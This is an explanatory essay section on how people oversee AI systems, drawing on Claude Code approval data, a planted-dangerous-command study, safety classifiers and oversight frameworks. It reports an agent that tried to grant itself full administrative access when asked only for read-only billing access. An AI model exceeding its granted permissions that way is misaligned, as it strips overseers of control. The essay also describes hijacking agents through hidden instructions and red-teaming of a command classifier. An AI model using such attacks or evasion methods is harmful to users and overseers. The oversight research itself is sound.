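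## What oversight can do when the overseer is part of the process

Some of the best evidence of what an overseer can still do from inside the process comes from coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a long time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so the company has a large record of how people respond to repeated requests for permission.

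### What approval rates show

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips the requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request.

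Experienced users oversee the agent differently from new ones. Blockchain News reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they act less as a gate and more as a switch. The rise in automatic approval may not mean that users trust the agent more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the Anthropic study behind these figures, notes that some users may be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session.

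A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them. A reviewer who rejects three commands in 100 at random approves 97 per cent and catches only 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. A *classifier*, a program that sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

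| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human check to every command would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of six. The testers reviewed the commands without the classifier's help, so the most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both.

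The testers worked on unfamiliar code they had no stake in, so real users might do better. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the user's approval with the classifier's verdict as the default. Still, the measured catch rate was only 14 per cent, so real users could do much better than the testers and still miss most of what they should catch.

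Users appear to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a mistake. But they must at least have read it closely enough to disagree.

### Four conditions and a working definition

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

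| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a loan officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The bank pays out before her rejection takes effect |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | She doesn't know that the model is weak on self-employed applicants |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out | Her mind wanders after six hours of similar files |
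| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with due regard for other people's interests | Her bonus depends on how many loans she approves |

They hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore responsible for the task and wants to do it properly. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

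Sterz and colleagues treat independent judgement as a support for epistemic access rather than a separate condition, because people who have seen a machine's answer tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. This makes the loss of independent judgement hard to detect. An officer whose idea of a risky applicant has drifted towards the model's output may still have the authority, alertness and good intentions she had before, but she has lost some of the knowledge she would need to notice the drift.

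A measure can support one condition while weakening another. If an officer has to justify her decisions, she may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the model, she may stop overruling it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Because the activity is deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice an error is not an overseer. Oversight counts as effective in the paper if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an officer could meet all four earlier conditions and still be ineffective if the files contained no sign of the model's mistakes.

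Their framework has a *task layer*, where people and machines do the work, and an *oversight layer* around it. The layers consist of roles, and one person can have several, so an overseer can be part of the process. For example, a radiologist who uses a program to look for bleeding in brain scans belongs to the task layer, but when she corrects the program's report, she also acts in the oversight layer. As in Baum and Laux's layered oversight, other people oversee the process from further away, such as a developer who checks whether accuracy is falling over many scans.

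Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if she can act and some available action would help. These distinctions help diagnose failures. Anthropic's testers had the dangerous command on their screens and a way to reject it, so they must have failed to notice it or to understand what it would do, and a better stop button would not have helped them.

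Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. An overseer may take over when the machine fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two perform better together than either does alone. A bank should decide which of these it wants from its officers, because an officer who only takes over during a breakdown needs skill but little independence from the model. The researchers applied the framework's template for describing an oversight arrangement to hiring and found that two people had overlapping oversight duties, so each might leave the work to the other. They have not yet tested whether organisations that use the template suffer less harm.

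### Restoring independence

An overseer who records her own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation cannot base her judgement on it. Experiments support this precaution, although people lose much of the benefit if they can revise their answer afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues list the precaution among remedies for people who oversee AI agents, and add that it leaves a record for auditors. A milder version lets the user choose whether and when to see the machine's output. Both versions take time, and users may resent them. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters the machine's influence but also makes them less willing to accept the system.

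The method is harder to use with an agent, because an overseer who works out her own version of a 60-step task loses most of the benefit of having an agent. She could instead list beforehand which files the agent should change and which it must leave alone, then compare the list with what it did.

Another way to protect independence is to separate the person who acts from the person who oversees. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interviews and prevent unfairness in the program that ranks them. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want overseers who do not benefit when the machine's output is approved. They argue from incentives and do not report a test of the arrangement. A separate overseer costs a second salary and may know less about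 each case.

Adding a second person to repeat a check may achieve little. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a review of automation research, warned that people often make less effort when they share a monitoring task. Suppose two officers would each catch 80 per cent of bad loans alone. If they worked just as hard together and made independent errors, they would miss 4 per cent. If each relied on the other and caught only 60 per cent, they would miss 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one officer working alone.

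Reviewers at a higher level, whom Baum and Laux also recommend, avoid some of this problem because they do a different job with different evidence. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's command classifier and described some of its successful attacks to the company. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks it had kept secret, which meant Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to pass the test. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

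Outside evaluators may be more independent than a company's own staff, but they still depend on the company for access. Like other higher-level reviewers, they mostly correct future versions of a system.

### Restoring attention

An overseer's attention is limited, and checking everything is often a poor way to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked students' answers to two exercises. Each exercise had 41 answers, so checking all 82 left less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. Participants had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases or looked for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make.

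Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for fewer, more important approvals. A developer can specify which actions an agent may take alone, have a program check whatever does not need human judgement, and present related changes to the user together. Auto mode, Anthropic's new default, does some of this. Its classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

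Anthropic compared the two methods in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users had chosen their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison included only flagged sessions.

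Showing people fewer requests will probably not be enough to make them good reviewers. In the experiment, testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sensible if the reviews are rare and the user knows the system well, but a company that follows it should measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

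A filter also limits what the overseer can see. Sterz and colleagues describe one careful design, in which a program proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose from every possible answer. But when the right answer is not in the set, the person cannot choose it.

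*Planted errors*, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, reveal an overseer's failures. A bank could add loan files with known faults to an officer's queue and see how many she approved. If she began to miss them, it could give her a break, different work or more training. Knowing that some files contain planted faults may also keep her alert. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it did not test whether they improve it.

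The bank would need many planted files to estimate one officer's catch rate well. If she caught eight out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 per cent. If she caught 40 out of 50, the range would narrow to about 66 to 90 per cent. These files take up working time, and the bank must make sure it never pays out on one by mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without doing the job better. For instance, an officer could learn to recognise planted files by their style.

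Rotation, breaks and shared shifts do not require a tired overseer to recognise that she is tired. The decline in the testers' performance gives some reason to try them. However, an overseer who takes over a long task halfway through has to work out what the agent has done, and she may miss an error that depends on an earlier step. Handing over between tasks would avoid this, but some agents now work for hours on a single task.

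### Three months with a better interface

Attention also depends on whether overseers think the work is worth doing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for a university statistics course. The assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on how it should have behaved. The students and the assistant had 2,493 interactions during the course, far too many to check as they happened.

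The tutors found the task manageable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a way to save conversations for later;
- feedback on the tutors' own comments;
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors;
- messages to students;
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on what the tutors had written so far.

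The filter and the sharing page were the most successful changes. Tutors could concentrate on conversations that interested them, and one said that sharing cases created "a sense of community". All but one tutor reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But the tutors were still unsure whether their work mattered, because the assistant changed only once in response to it.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and sometimes gave contradictory comments. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this problem. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody with authority over the course has to decide how much help a student should get. A bank has the same problem if it asks its officers to correct "unfair" recommendations without telling them what it considers fair.

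The study covered eight people for three months, with only about three weeks of the new interface and no comparison group. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Tutors who choose the most interesting conversations may enjoy the work more but never find a fault that occurs mainly in dull ones. A course team could prevent this by assigning some conversations at random.

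The findings also point to a conflict between keeping overseers motivated and keeping them independent. Tutors wanted the assistant to respond visibly to their comments, and some valued the task because they learned from the assistant's answers. A faster response would give tutors more influence, but it would also tie the assistant's behaviour more closely to their judgement. If they also learned from the assistant, they would have less independent knowledge for assessing it. A bank that showed an officer how each of her decisions had changed the model would face the same conflict.

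### Restoring skill

Bainbridge wanted plant operators to keep their skills by regularly working without the machine. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who supervise agents, partly because an organisation may otherwise have nobody who understands the work well enough to check it. The evidence that people lose skill while using AI is still thin. A trial that randomly assigned some professionals to regular unaided practice would show whether it preserves their skills.

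Unaided practice need not reduce an officer's output much. If she handles 40 files a day with the model and 25 without it, one unaided day a week reduces her output from 200 files to 185. The bank could also compare the decisions she makes without a recommendation on the screen with those she makes with one. But her unaided decisions may still reflect habits she picked up from using the model, so the bank should judge them against known outcomes or an outside expert's opinion, not against the model.

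Practice in finding the machine's errors may also help. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing overseers faulty outputs in training so that they recognise them better later, though they note that such training has had inconsistent results. Overseers need attention as well as skill, because a skilled officer who trusts the model may not look for errors, and a beginner who looks carefully may still miss them.

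### When not to rely on a supervisor

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that some arrangements should not depend on a human supervisor at all. Drawing on Bainbridge and later research, they describe a *control problem* in which both experts and novices become complacent when they supervise a machine that is usually right. They conclude that nothing directly removes this tendency, so designers have to work around it.

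The danger is greatest when a machine is good enough to earn trust but not good enough to deserve it. Suppose a supervisor becomes less attentive as a machine improves, with these results for every 1,000 decisions:

| Machine's errors | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |

In this example, halving the machine's error rate makes the outcome worse, because the supervisor's attention falls faster than the number of errors. A further reduction improves the outcome, but by then the supervisor contributes almost nothing.

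With some exceptions, Zerilli and colleagues therefore advise against using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human. An organisation can wait until a system is that good, or divide a decision into parts and automate only those where the machine meets that standard. The person then works on the other parts instead of watching the machine. They also allow a plainly unreliable tool as an aid, since people are less likely to trust it too much, but they urge great caution.

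Their main example is a system that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation planned to introduce in 2018. The corporation received about two million injury claims a year and accepted about 96 per cent of them. The system would accept simple claims automatically and send the rest to staff, but it could not reject any. Staff would not have to approve its decisions individually, and a wrongly accepted claim would cost the corporation money without denying an injured person treatment.

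Lending is harder to divide this way, because approving a loan can also harm the applicant. The bank might let its model approve small loans to people with ample income and leave all other cases to officers who do not see the model's recommendation. The officers would keep their independence and practise their skills on real files. But they would see only the difficult files, so someone would still have to check a sample of the automatic approvals.

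Anthropic's experiment gives this argument some support, since the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. It still missed 11 per cent of them, far short of the near-perfect reliability that Zerilli and colleagues want before people can safely stop paying attention. A single classifier can also make the same mistake for every user, while individual reviewers' errors are more scattered. The person who tests the classifier therefore becomes more important when it replaces the people who review each command.

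### Limits set in advance

Anticipatory correction, in which people limit what a machine may do before it starts, lets an overseer decide when she is rested and the machine is not waiting for an answer. In auto mode, for example, the classifier should never approve an action that would send a company's secrets to an outside destination, and administrators can add other prohibitions. A user who wants to take a prohibited action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

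Limits set in advance are useful when an agent tries to do more than its task requires. An employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Someone who had already ruled out such roles would not have needed to notice the mistake in a long list of requests.

Limits set in advance are only as good as the judgement behind them. A tired user who clicks "don't ask again" on her eightieth request also sets such a limit, and it may stay in force after she has rested. Many Claude Code users had written rules broad enough to permit almost any command. Auto mode now ignores such rules, so the company in effect restricts the limits users may set.

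A rule broad enough to exclude every harmful action may also prevent useful work, so people have to revise the limits as they learn what the agent does. Faas and colleagues expect revising limits to be more varied than watching a screen or reading logs. But they note that researchers have not yet studied it empirically, and the people who set the limits may find it as hard as the tutors did to see whether their decisions help anyone.

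### Whether better-aligned systems would need overseers

Some people expect the problem to disappear as developers improve *alignment*, how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want. If a system rarely does anything harmful, an overseer has little to correct, and her mistaken interventions may do more harm than good.

Recent tests offer some support for this view. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator commissioned by Anthropic, tried to hijack coding agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. An average of 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models running without permission checks, compared with 5.83 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic reviewer. In these tests, the choice of model mattered more than whether there was a reviewer. But resistance to hidden instructions is only one part of alignment. The evaluators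 had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that the claim depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. They also think a perfect agent is unrealistic, because a system flexible enough to serve many people will face conflicting needs. Better alignment would not settle whether a loan model should follow the directors, the regulator or the applicant.

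Supporters could answer that developers can train systems to support oversight by giving low ratings to outputs that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that ordinary ratings would do this, since users often prefer fluent, confident answers that make them less sceptical. They accept such training as part of oversight if developers compare the ratings with independent measures of how well people are checking.

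Even if a system became good enough to need no overseer, someone would have to establish that it was. A bank might reasonably stop reviewing every recommendation after its model had passed demanding tests. But if the bank stopped checking altogether, it would no longer know whether the next version was as good. For each new version, officers could instead judge a random sample of files without seeing the model's recommendations.
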